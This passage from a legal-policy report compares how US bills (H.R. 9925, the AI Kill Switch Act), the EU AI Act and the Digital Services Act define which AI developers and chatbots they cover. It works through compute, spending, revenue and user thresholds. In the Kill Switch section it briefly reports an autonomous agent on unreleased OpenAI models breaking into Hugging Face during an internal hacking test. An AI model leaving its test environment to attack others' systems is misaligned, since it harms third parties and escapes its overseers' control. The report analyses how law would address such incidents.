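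There is a case for putting the heavier duties on either firm. The conglomerate can afford a compliance department and can probably put its model in front of far more people. The laboratory spends more than twice as much on AI, so it is more likely to be working on the next dangerous ability. SB 53 puts the heavier duties on a firm that may only be trying AI out. This is roughly the mistake that Bommasani and colleagues warned about, and the spending test in H.R. 9925 corrects it.

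The correction has a drawback, because the two models might be equally dangerous. If a thief stole the conglomerate's model and used it to hurt people, the harm would be no smaller because the company had spent only $600 million. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will probably be in the conglomerate's position, able to train a model with more than 10^26 operations without spending close to $1 billion.

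H.R. 9925 also keeps a revenue test. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on AI could stay under $50 million in revenue, and so in the lightest tier, for a long time if it put off selling anything until it had a much stronger model. It would not have to send the Commerce Department the regular reports on internal use, even though its models would be used only internally. The test presumably protects research institutes and young companies, but a developer that spends $3 billion on AI can afford to hire an auditor.

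The result for the conglomerate depends on the 36-month window. If it spent $600 million every year, its total would be $1.8 billion and it would be in the same middle tier as the laboratory, though SB 53 would still treat the two differently.

### Which developers keep their state duties

As introduced, H.R. 9925 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect children and apply general laws on matters such as privacy.

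This would leave the conglomerate less regulated than it is now and give the laboratory more duties. The conglomerate would lose its duty under SB 53 to publish a risk plan, and it would spend too little for the federal duty to apply.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline of a different approach, in which federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. California could still require a plan from the conglomerate, and federal law would require one from the laboratory. Developers would also have to keep track of several sets of tiers, which the industry hopes to avoid. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), published ten days later, reported that Trahan had not yet released the full text. The announced change concerns state laws, and the July tiers are still the only ones in a published bill.

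The July clause could also affect developers too small for any federal tier, because it blocks certain state rules about "an AI model" without limiting them to frontier models. If California required the developer of the small biology model to publish its safety tests, the developer could argue that the clause blocks this requirement, even though federal law requires nothing of it. California could reply that the bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so rules about a small model's dangers fall outside the clause. A court would have to decide unless Congress clarified the wording.

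LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed H.R. 9925 as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. If the bill hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, it will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026). Democratic control probably makes a federal floor, which states could exceed, more likely than a ceiling.

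### The AI Kill Switch Act and systems used only inside a company

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced another bill on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) describes it as requiring developers of the most powerful AI systems to be able to slow them down or shut them off. The text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) puts the duty on whoever operates a system, which need not be the company that trained it.

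The system must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, at US market prices for cloud computing. The operator must offer it to third parties, for example through an API or a hosted service, and the operator and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An operator that meets these tests must be able to stop the system and cut off its users, and must report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could also order a shutdown after an incident.

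H.R. 9917 uses the same $500 million threshold as California's SB 53 but counts only revenue from the AI system, not the company's total revenue. The conglomerate, with revenue of $6.7 billion a year, would be covered only if at least $500 million of that came from its model. The laboratory's total revenue is far too low for it to be covered. A software company that built its product on a rented model could be covered if it earned enough from the product, and it would then need a way to stop the model from running in its own service.

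Counting the previous year's revenue creates a gap for new systems. A model released in March 2027 would have no revenue from 2026. If each new model counts as a separate technology, the operator would have no duties for that model until January 2028, when a newer one might already have replaced it. The Department of Homeland Security could avoid this by treating successive versions as one system, but the bill doesn't require it to.

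The cost test may have the opposite problem with old systems. The early version of RAISE used the price of computing at the start of training, but H.R. 9917 refers to the "prevailing" price without giving a date. If the department used the current price each year, the calculated cost of a system that took $120 million to develop could fall to $60 million, and the bill would no longer cover it even though it was just as capable.

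A developer that uses its system only internally is the most clearly exempt. For example, a company could spend $400 million on computing to develop an agent and let only its own researchers use it. Because the agent earns no revenue and no third party has access to it, the company isn't a covered entity and would not have to be able to shut the agent down.

The answer is less certain for a company like OpenAI, which already sells other large systems. Those sales arguably make OpenAI a covered entity that needs a shutdown capability for all its systems above the cost threshold, including unreleased ones. The more natural reading is that the duties apply to a system only after the company offers it to third parties and earns $500 million from it.

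In July 2026, an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The breach began in an internal test of the agent's hacking abilities and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. But the printed text is dated 13 July, more than a week before that disclosure, so its drafters may not have considered how it would apply to such a case.

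Besides the model being unreleased, another obstacle to applying the bill is that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could say that the whole episode was part of a test. The department could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that an agent attacking another company's computers has left any such environment. That is a good answer on red-teaming, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could still argue that the episode falls under that phrase.

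H.R. 9925 handles this kind of case better. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whether or not the developer has released the model, and has no exemption for losses of control that begin during a test. Every frontier developer has to report such incidents, whatever its revenue. SB 53's loss-of-control category covers only incidents that cause death or bodily injury, so a break-in that harmed only computers would have to qualify in some other way, for example because the model deceived its developer.

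The numbers in H.R. 9917 might soon change, because the Department of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered systems and covered companies within 90 days of enactment and again every year. It would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the abilities of the systems and whether their weights are available. Unlike the Under Secretary in H.R. 9925, it could either broaden or narrow the definitions. It could probably cover internal systems too, though a company might challenge a rule that removed a condition Congress had written into the statute.

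Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

### Restricting a model without a threshold

Officials can also single out a company's models directly. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models without using a compute or revenue threshold to select them. This approach is as flexible as designation under the EU AI Act, and as hard for developers to predict. Because officials don't have to restrict every other model of the same size, people may suspect the choice was political, and competitors may fear they will be next.

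H.R. 9925 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or limit the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The model would have to be above 10^26 operations, but the developer's revenue and spending wouldn't matter. A developer that broke an order could have to pay up to $10 million a day.

The Secretary could first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment. This order would last at most 45 days, and the developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem before it was issued. A final order would require a written finding with reasons and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the order. The developer could also challenge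 a final order in federal court in Washington.

An order would also cover some models that the bill's ordinary duties don't. By default, it would apply to modified versions of the restricted model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. A student model distilled from the restricted one could fall under the order even if training it took only 2 × 10^24 operations. But the order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted together with them. A rival that had collected the outputs on its own could keep using its student model unless the Secretary had separate grounds to act against it.

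The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to block a restriction that bypassed the procedure. But officials who relied on a different reason, such as the need to keep a technology from a foreign government, could argue that the procedure did not apply.

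## Presuming systemic risk and hearing objections under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most advanced, but the developer can try to avoid the resulting duties by arguing otherwise. The European Commission can also add models below that threshold. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, a developer whose model passes 10^26 operations keeps its duties even if it shows that the model is harmless.

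A developer working out its position has to deal with three numbers, which differ in legal force.

| Question | Number | What the number does |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model general-purpose? | 10^23 operations, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text | Suggests an answer, which the model's real abilities can overturn |
| Does it have high-impact capabilities? | 10^25 operations | Decides the question unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise |
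| Does it have a high impact through its reach? | 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Creates a presumption on one of the seven criteria for designating a model |

### Large models that do one narrow task

The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do many distinct tasks. Nobody can list all the tasks in advance, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) use the test in the first row of the table. The draft treated that test as a rebuttable presumption, but Orrick notes that the final version calls it only "an indicative criterion". The Commission also raised the draft's threshold from 10^22 to 10^23 because its examples of models below 10^23 came from universities and research non-profits, and it decided those models were not typical of the ones the Act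 should cover.

Under the guidelines, a model that used well over 10^23 operations still falls outside the category if it can do only one narrow kind of task. Each of the guidelines' examples below used 10^24 operations.

| Model | Meets the 10^23 test? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes text, after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably |
| Transcribes speech | Yes | No |
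| Reads text aloud | Yes | No |
| Increases the resolution of images | Yes | No |
| Composes songs from written prompts and lyrics | Yes | No |
| Plays chess or video games | No | No |
| Models the weather | No | No |

The third column would correct one of the errors that Wang and colleagues warned about, in which a compute threshold covers a harmless climate model. The image example is slightly odd because the test refers to making images from text and this model starts with an image, but that doesn't change the result.

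Under another exception, a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of distinct tasks. So the developer of the small biology model from the earlier test cases can't rely entirely on its model producing DNA sequences rather than language. The Commission might decide that predicting, designing and classifying sequences are distinct enough tasks.

The rules apply only if the developer also places the model on the EU market, for example by offering it through an API or as a download. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this also includes using the model in internal processes that are essential to a service for other people or that affect people's rights in the EU. A bank that trained its own large model and used it to decide on loans could therefore be covered without selling the model. An agent that only a company's own researchers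 use would probably not be covered, because the Act's definition excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. The American Kill Switch bill has a similar gap.

### Notifying the Commission before training starts

Suppose a company decides on 1 March to train a language model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The computing would cost about $10 million at Heim and Koessler's prices. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10^25, so its deadline is 15 March, even if training doesn't start until April. The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the company calculated it.

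If training starts on 1 April and runs at a steady pace for 90 days, it will pass 10^25 floating-point operations after 60 days, at the end of May. From then on the company must also evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. Publishing the weights under an open-source licence doesn't remove these duties. It also doesn't exempt the company from the ordinary documentation rules, as it can for developers of less advanced models.

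A company that expects to stay below the threshold has to keep counting the computation it spends on a model after release. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after starting its main pre-training run as work on the same model. If the company used 8 × 10^24 operations to train a model and another 3 × 10^24 to improve its reasoning a year later, the total of 1.1 × 10^25 would cross the threshold, and the company would have to notify the Commission then. This avoids many arguments about whether an update is a new model. A different rule applies when another company makes the changes.

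Under the guidelines, a developer that generates 100 samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100. But it doesn't have to count the compute used to generate publicly accessible data. A company that used 9 × 10^24 operations for training and 2 × 10^24 to generate private data would be above the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^25. If it published the data, its total would apparently fall to 9 × 10^24, although the model would be just as capable. Few companies would want to give their rivals the data, but one close to the threshold might.

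If a developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company in this example, the maximum fine would exceed the cost of the computing.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this extra time to a model's whole lifecycle, so it seems to cover later versions built on the same pre-training run. That gives developers a modest reason to keep improving an old model until 2027 instead of training a new one.

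### Objecting to the classification

The company may send an objection with its notification, arguing that the model won't have high-impact capabilities. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission expects benchmark results, and will accept forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises the company to describe the model's size, training data, training methods and expected use of tools.

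This is difficult because *Article 52*, as the European Commission reproduces it, refers to arguments presented with the notification, which is due before training has produced any results. The company therefore has to predict how capable the model will be, for example by training smaller versions and extrapolating from their scores. Large laboratories do this routinely, but a company training its first model of this size may not have anyone who knows how.

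The Commission decides on objections, and the developer bears the burden of proof. The developer's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a demanding standard. The Commission will consider both the model's test scores and how far its compute exceeds 10^25. Before refusing an objection, the Commission must show the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. It must also give reasons for its final decision.

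The developer has to comply with the extra duties while it waits for the Commission to answer its objection. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify but sets no deadline for that answer. If the Commission accepts the objection, the duties end on the day the developer learns of the decision. The developer must notify again if the relevant facts change substantially, or if it learns that the Commission relied on incomplete or misleading information. A company couldn't keep its exemption if its model turned out to be much more capable than it had predicted.

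The Commission says that the level of capability that counts as high-impact will rise as models improve. This helps the company with the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP model, which would have been close to GPT-4 in 2023 but today would have about 3 per cent of Grok 4's estimated compute. Objections could therefore partly substitute for a higher threshold, with each model considered separately.

Developers can't easily contest the presumption of systemic risk for a model that has fallen behind since its release. Article 52 lets them ask for a later reassessment if the Commission designated the model under Annex XIII, but it has no such procedure for a model covered because of its compute. The developer of a model that was among the best in 2025 might therefore have no clear way to get it reclassified in 2028. This may be the safer result, since old models keep their abilities, but it fits poorly with a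 definition that depends on how a model compares with its rivals.

A developer can also concede that its model is highly capable but argue that it still poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, it can't base this argument on having good safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to carry out the extra duties rather than grounds for exemption. Otherwise a developer could avoid outside scrutiny of its safeguards by claiming that they worked. The guidelines don't give an example of a successful argument that a highly capable model poses no systemic risk.

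### Designating a model below the threshold

*Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, also covers models with capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models, if the Commission designates them. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to such models has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the time enforcement began in August 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

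Suppose a European company trains a model with 40 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens, mainly to read contracts and invoices. That takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the threshold. The company sells access to 15,000 firms in the EU. Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act, lists seven criteria for deciding whether to designate such a model:

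1. The number of parameters.
2. The quality or size of the training data.
3. The compute used in training, or other signs of it, such as cost, time and energy.
4. The types of input and output, with biological sequences given as an example.
5. Benchmark results and other evidence of ability, including how easily the model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works and which tools it can use.
6. The model's reach among businesses.
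7. The number of registered end users.

The first three criteria would probably count against designating the company's model, because it is much smaller than the leading models. The fourth is more relevant to the small biology model, but the Commission could designate that model only if it counted as general-purpose.

The fifth could decide the matter if the model works as an agent, because the European Commission's guidance on AI agents says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive" in a designation. This partly answers Sexton's worry that rules written for models will miss products like Codex, which get some of their power from the tools around a model. But the Commission would still designate the model, not the product.

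Under the sixth criterion, the Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach if it has been available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The company's model easily exceeds that number. Selling only to businesses therefore does not protect a developer under this part of the Act, and having many business customers makes designation more likely.

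The Act doesn't define a registered business user. The word "established" suggests that the number refers to firms, not their employees, so a bank with 12,000 staff would probably count once. It is less clear how to count a reseller's clients. If a software firm builds an invoice tool on the model and sells it to 9,000 clients, the model's developer may have only one registered customer, the software firm. Including the clients would better reflect the effects of a model failure, but the developer might not know how many there are. The criterion works worst for open-weight models, because people can download them without registering with anyone.

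Passing 10,000 business users doesn't by itself lead to designation, because *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. It is also unclear whether the European Commission could designate a model with ordinary abilities just because many firms depend on it. Article 51 refers to capabilities or impact, which suggests that impact could be enough. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the model's provider could argue that a model without them can't pose one. The Commission's published Q&A on the Act describes systemic risk as coming from the most advanced models "or from other models that have an equivalent impact", which favours the broader reading, but only the EU's courts can settle the point.

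If the Commission designated the model, the extra duties would apply to its developer from the day the developer was notified, but not to the 15,000 firms that use the model or the software firm that resells it. After six months the developer could ask for a reassessment, but only for new reasons that had arisen since the decision. To argue that the original decision was wrong, it would have to go to court.

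### The procedure in practice since August 2025

Outsiders can't easily tell how developers have used these procedures. Notifications go through a confidential system called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. But a model whose developer had objected successfully would be missing from the list, as would a model that had never come near the threshold. Article 52 also doesn't require the Commission to publish its reasons for accepting an objection.

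The Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026. Later that month it asked more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Commission hasn't named the companies, and a request for information doesn't mean a company has broken the law.

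In July 2026, the EU adopted the Act's first major revision, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. The threshold is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July.

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has been studying how to classify models. It runs a pool of experts who advise on which models are general-purpose and which pose systemic risk, and it published the studies by Erben and colleagues. So far this work hasn't replaced compute, which the guidelines call "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one at present. The guidelines also say that the Commission will keep looking for other measures that small companies could use with relative ease. Benchmarks are one possibility, but until the Commission chooses some and sets a passing score, a developer preparing an objection has to guess which results will persuade the Commission.

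### A presumption compared with a fixed threshold

A presumption should be more accurate than a fixed threshold, because mistakes can be corrected. But the corrections mainly exempt harmless models, because the developer of a dangerous model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations has a good reason not to draw attention to it. To find such a model, the Commission depends on its scientific panel, whistleblowers and complaints from firms that build on the model, and it opened channels for these reports when enforcement began.

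Objecting also costs money, and the longer the decision takes, the less a developer can gain. Suppose the extra duties cost a company €200,000 a month for the 18 months that its model is on sale, and an objection costs €300,000 and has an even chance of success. If the Commission decides after 6 months, the expected saving is €1.2 million, four times the cost of objecting. If it decides after 15 months, the expected saving is €300,000 and the company breaks even. The saving would probably be smaller in both cases, because much of the testing comes before release.

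An objection costs roughly the same whatever the company's size, so it burdens small companies more. The leading laboratories would gain little from objecting, because their best models are plainly among the most advanced. The procedure is most useful to a rich company that is some way behind them, such as the conglomerate in the previous section. If the conglomerate and a start-up each trained a similar model with 1.5 × 10^25 operations, the conglomerate could pay for lawyers, test results and forecasts, while the start-up might accept the extra duties. The law would then apply its stricter rules only to the poorer company, even though the two models were equally risky.

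In its guidelines, the European Commission promises to give "particular consideration" to developers that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025, and encourages developers to talk to its staff informally during training. This may make compliance easier, but it doesn't make an objection easier to win.

A fixed threshold would treat the two companies alike, and both could work out their duties with a simple calculation. The Commission would have no objections to hear, which would save it more work as the threshold gets older, because more models pass it and most of their developers could plausibly claim to be behind the leaders. But a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover all of these models until the Commission changed the number, which it has been slow to do.

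Raising the threshold would spare most of these developers from having to object. It would also end their duty to notify, so the Commission would know less about models just behind the frontier, including any it might want to designate. The Commission could avoid this by keeping the duty to notify at 10^25 and applying the presumption only above a higher threshold, though that would probably require a change to the Act.

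Two smaller changes would make objections fairer without moving the threshold. A deadline for the Commission's decision would limit how long developers have to wait. If developers could also object again after training, a small company could submit test results, which it needs anyway, instead of forecasts it may not be able to make.

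## Covering a chatbot by its public use

The AI Act's duties on systemic risk apply to the models behind ChatGPT, while another EU law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), applies to ChatGPT itself. The DSA regulates services that pass on or store other people's information, such as social networks, online marketplaces and search engines. Its heaviest duties depend on how many people in the EU use a service each month, not on the company's revenue or the compute used to train a model.

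On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services that carry these heaviest duties, classing it as a "very large online search engine". It was the first AI chatbot to receive such a designation, according to Search Engine Journal.

### Why a chatbot counts as a search engine

The DSA's definition of a search engine, which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces, requires a service to let users search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject. The service must then return results, which can be "in any format".

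ChatGPT easily meets the first part. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) explains how it meets the second. When ChatGPT searches the web, it uses outside search providers and material from OpenAI's partners. Publishers can keep their sites out by the same methods they use with Google. The words "in principle" allow for such gaps, since even Google indexes only about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages. ChatGPT meets the third part because a few paragraphs with links are a format, just as a list of links is. The preamble to the AI Act also cites a chatbot that searches websites and combines what it finds into a single answer as an example of AI providing a search engine.

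According to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the European Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web". It therefore concluded that ChatGPT qualifies as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

The definition's requirement that a search engine be an "intermediary service" is harder to apply. The DSA lists three kinds of intermediary service: services that transmit information, services that store it briefly to speed up transmission, and hosting services, which store it at a user's request. Search engines aren't on the list. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that they are hosting services because they keep users' queries to improve and personalise results. Other scholars disagree about where search engines belong. Some, whom Lorente and Gardhouse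 cite, also object that a chatbot can't be hosting its answers, because the model rather than the user produces the text. This objection is weaker when the answer comes from a web search, since much of the content then belongs to other people.

### Reaching 45 million users

The heaviest duties apply from an average of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The European Commission's nonbinding *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains how to count users. A search engine counts people who submit a query and see the results, whether or not they have an account. Someone who uses both a phone and a laptop counts once. The company can leave out bots it can identify, and it publishes a six-month average at least twice a year.

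| Period ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The first two figures come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the latest comes from OpenAI's help page *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. The 159.1 million figure was the most recent when the Commission made its decision. ChatGPT search now has more EU users than Microsoft's Bing, which reported 119 million, and about half as many as Google Search, with 364 million.

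A six-month average lags behind rapid growth. Suppose a new assistant has no users for four months and then 120 million in each of the next two. Its average is 40 million, still below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission also needs time to decide. When OpenAI published its first figure above 45 million in October 2025, GDN Online reported a Commission spokesman as saying that large language models had to be assessed "case-by-case". The designation came ten months later, and OpenAI then had four months to comply.

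### Duties from January 2027

ChatGPT was already subject to the DSA's general duties for search engines. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that both OpenAI and the Commission had treated it that way since 2024.

The designation adds a duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. In the DSA, "systemic risks" covers the effects of a widely used service, while in the AI Act it refers to dangers specific to the most capable models. OpenAI has to consider illegal content, elections, public security, fundamental rights, and the physical and mental well-being of users, including children. An outside auditor must check its compliance every year, and approved researchers can request data. OpenAI must also keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows. A few weeks before the designation, it had announced that it would sell advertising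 in ChatGPT across Europe.

The maximum fine under the Digital Services Act is 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue, twice the AI Act's percentage for developers of general-purpose models. OpenAI will also have to pay up to 0.05 per cent of its worldwide net income towards the cost of its supervision, according to TechRepublic's *EU to Classify ChatGPT as VLOSE Under Digital Services Act*. A company that made a loss would presumably not have to contribute to that cost.

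Two sources give slightly different dates for the start of the new duties. StartupCafe's *Roblox, ChatGPT (OpenAI) și Reddit, desemnate drept platforme online foarte mari*, a Romanian news report, gives the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". If OpenAI was notified on the day of the announcement, the four months would end on 31 December.

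### Answers given without a search

OpenAI's figures cover only people who use ChatGPT's search feature. If someone pastes in a letter and asks for a shorter version, ChatGPT doesn't need to search the web. It isn't clear whether the new duties apply to that conversation.

Vermeulen and Lemoine observe that the Commission doesn't seem to have separated ChatGPT's functions. They compare this with Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network and not its messaging. They think the duties could still apply to the rest of ChatGPT in two ways. The DSA requires OpenAI to assess risks from the service and its "related systems", which could include the chat function. Even if they don't, OpenAI would still have to examine the model to some extent when assessing search, because the model's training and how it ranks sources affect what searchers read.

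The second route wouldn't help much with some of the most serious harms. If a teenager talks to ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts, the conversation may never involve a web search, and the ranking of sources has little to do with the danger. Only the "related systems" argument would clearly bring such a conversation into the assessment. The Commission says it can investigate related systems "where applicable", which leaves open whether they include conversations like this one.

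Lorente and Gardhouse would also count answers that a chatbot gives without searching as search results. They think a model's weights work roughly like an index, because the model absorbed much of the internet in training and gives the information back on request. They worry that a narrower reading would put form above substance. But their reading stretches the definition a long way, because a model that answers from its weights isn't searching any website, as the chatbot described in the AI Act's preamble does.

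They also suggest treating ChatGPT partly as an online platform, the DSA's category for services such as social networks that store users' material and spread it to the public. Paying customers can build custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and files, and publish them for any registered user. OpenAI could reply that this is a minor feature. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) excludes services whose public sharing is minor and can't technically work without the main service. It would also be hard to show that custom GPTs had passed 45 million users, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people use them.

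The user count has a similar problem. ChatGPT can search without being asked, so Lorente and Gardhouse would count all its users. Vermeulen and Lemoine call the 159.1 million "only a slice" of ChatGPT's users in the EU but don't give a total. The difference may be smaller than that phrase suggests. Lorente and Gardhouse cite a figure of 46 per cent for the share of queries that use search. If every query had that chance, a person who sent ten queries in a month would be 99.8 per cent likely to get at least one answer based on a search. But queries vary between users, and someone who only uses ChatGPT to rewrite emails may never get one.

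### Public and business versions of the same chatbot

A rule based on public use covers the first test case, a public chatbot on a frontier model. ChatGPT is the designated service, and it would stay designated even if OpenAI replaced Astra with a much smaller model.

The second test case is a business subscription to the same chatbot. Neither the Commission in its announcement nor OpenAI in its user count mentions such subscriptions, so it is unclear whether the service or the count includes them.

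The DSA's wording gives some support for including employees who use ChatGPT through a business subscription. Its preamble lists business users among the recipients of a service, and its definition of a search engine depends on what people can do with it, regardless of who pays. These employees can search the web much as other users can. However, before companies published their first user counts, ten Thije and van Hoboken warned in *Average monthly active recipients in the DSA* that a provider might claim to run separate platforms for regular users and businesses. OpenAI could make the same argument about ChatGPT Enterprise, which has its own contracts and settings, but it would have to explain why a different contract makes a different service when the models and tools are much the same.

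It is also unclear how to count a company with 12,000 employees. The DSA defines a recipient as any natural or legal person who uses the service, so the company could count as a single recipient. But its employees submit the queries and read the results, so 12,000 is the more natural count here, unlike under the AI Act's test of registered business users. An employee who also has a personal account should count once if both accounts belong to the same service. But OpenAI might not be able to match the accounts, and the Commission says the duty to count doesn't allow companies to track people.

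ChatGPT passes the threshold whether or not its business plans count as a separate service, because it has more than four times the required number of users. The distinction could matter for a smaller rival. An assistant with 35 million public users and 15 million people on business plans would pass if all 50 million counted together, but not if the business plans were a separate service. For OpenAI, the question is whether the risk assessment and the audit must cover its business customers.

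### Rival assistants

Writing for companies' legal advisers, Mondaq expects the decision to affect any assistant that can search the web and has enough users in the EU. It advises companies to start assessing their risks before they reach the threshold, because four months is little time to prepare.

An assistant inside a larger service may already be covered. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* cites a European Commission source who said the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's chatbot Grok is part of X. X is a designated platform with about 115 million users, so the Commission could open an investigation covering Grok in January 2026 without first counting Grok's own users. A separate app built on the same model would need 45 million users of its own to be covered.

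The way a company counts users could also influence how it designs its product. Suppose an assistant has 60 million monthly users, but only 40 million of them see search results. The assistant is below the threshold under OpenAI's method, and its developer could keep it there by making it search less often. Users would then get more answers from the model's memory, which are harder to check and may be out of date.

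Some developers may want their assistants to count as search engines. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, has its own definition of a search engine. Since a decision in July 2026, a chatbot that searches the web and fits this definition can be eligible to receive search data from Google, as Search Engine Journal reported. The law could also burden developers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the European Commission might eventually use it to designate ChatGPT as a "gatekeeper", which would require further tests.

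### Two laws that leave out business use

California's SB 243 and China's 2023 measures on generative AI also apply to services, but neither sets a minimum number of users. Both exclude some business uses, but in different ways.

SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, covers "companion chatbots", AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. The operator must have a procedure for responding when users express suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they should take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

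The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT could be covered even though OpenAI doesn't sell it as a companion. The law excludes a bot that is "used only for" customer service, a business's operational purposes, internal research and a few similar tasks. Because of the word "only", having some business customers doesn't exempt a chatbot that the public uses for companionship.

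A business subscription is harder to classify. The exclusion should apply if staff use the chatbot only for work, but work is no longer its only use once an employee starts confiding in it. A court might decide that the employer's purpose matters more than one person's behaviour, since otherwise a single conversation could change the status of the whole product. But the text refers to how the bot is used and doesn't mention why the employer bought it.

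China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. They don't apply to companies, research institutions and other organisations that develop or use the technology without offering such a service to the public there. A public chatbot is covered even if few people use it. Providers of services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

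An employer that gives its own staff a chatbot would be outside the Chinese measures. It is less clear whether the measures cover the company that sells the chatbot to the employer, because they don't define "the public". They do count organisations as users and API access as a service, which suggests that a company selling only to businesses may still be covered.

The two exclusions can give opposite results for the same product. SB 243 doesn't cover a shop's chatbot that only handles customer service, but the Chinese measures probably do because any shopper can use it. If the shop gave its staff a chatbot to keep them company on night shifts, SB 243 could cover it but the Chinese measures wouldn't.

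| | Public chatbot | Business subscription |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Covered if it searches the web, with the heaviest duties from 45 million users | Not settled |
| SB 243 | Covered if it can meet social needs | Excluded if staff use it only for work |
| China's 2023 measures | Covered if offered to the public in mainland China | Employer's own use excluded, seller's position unclear |

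### User numbers as a measure of danger

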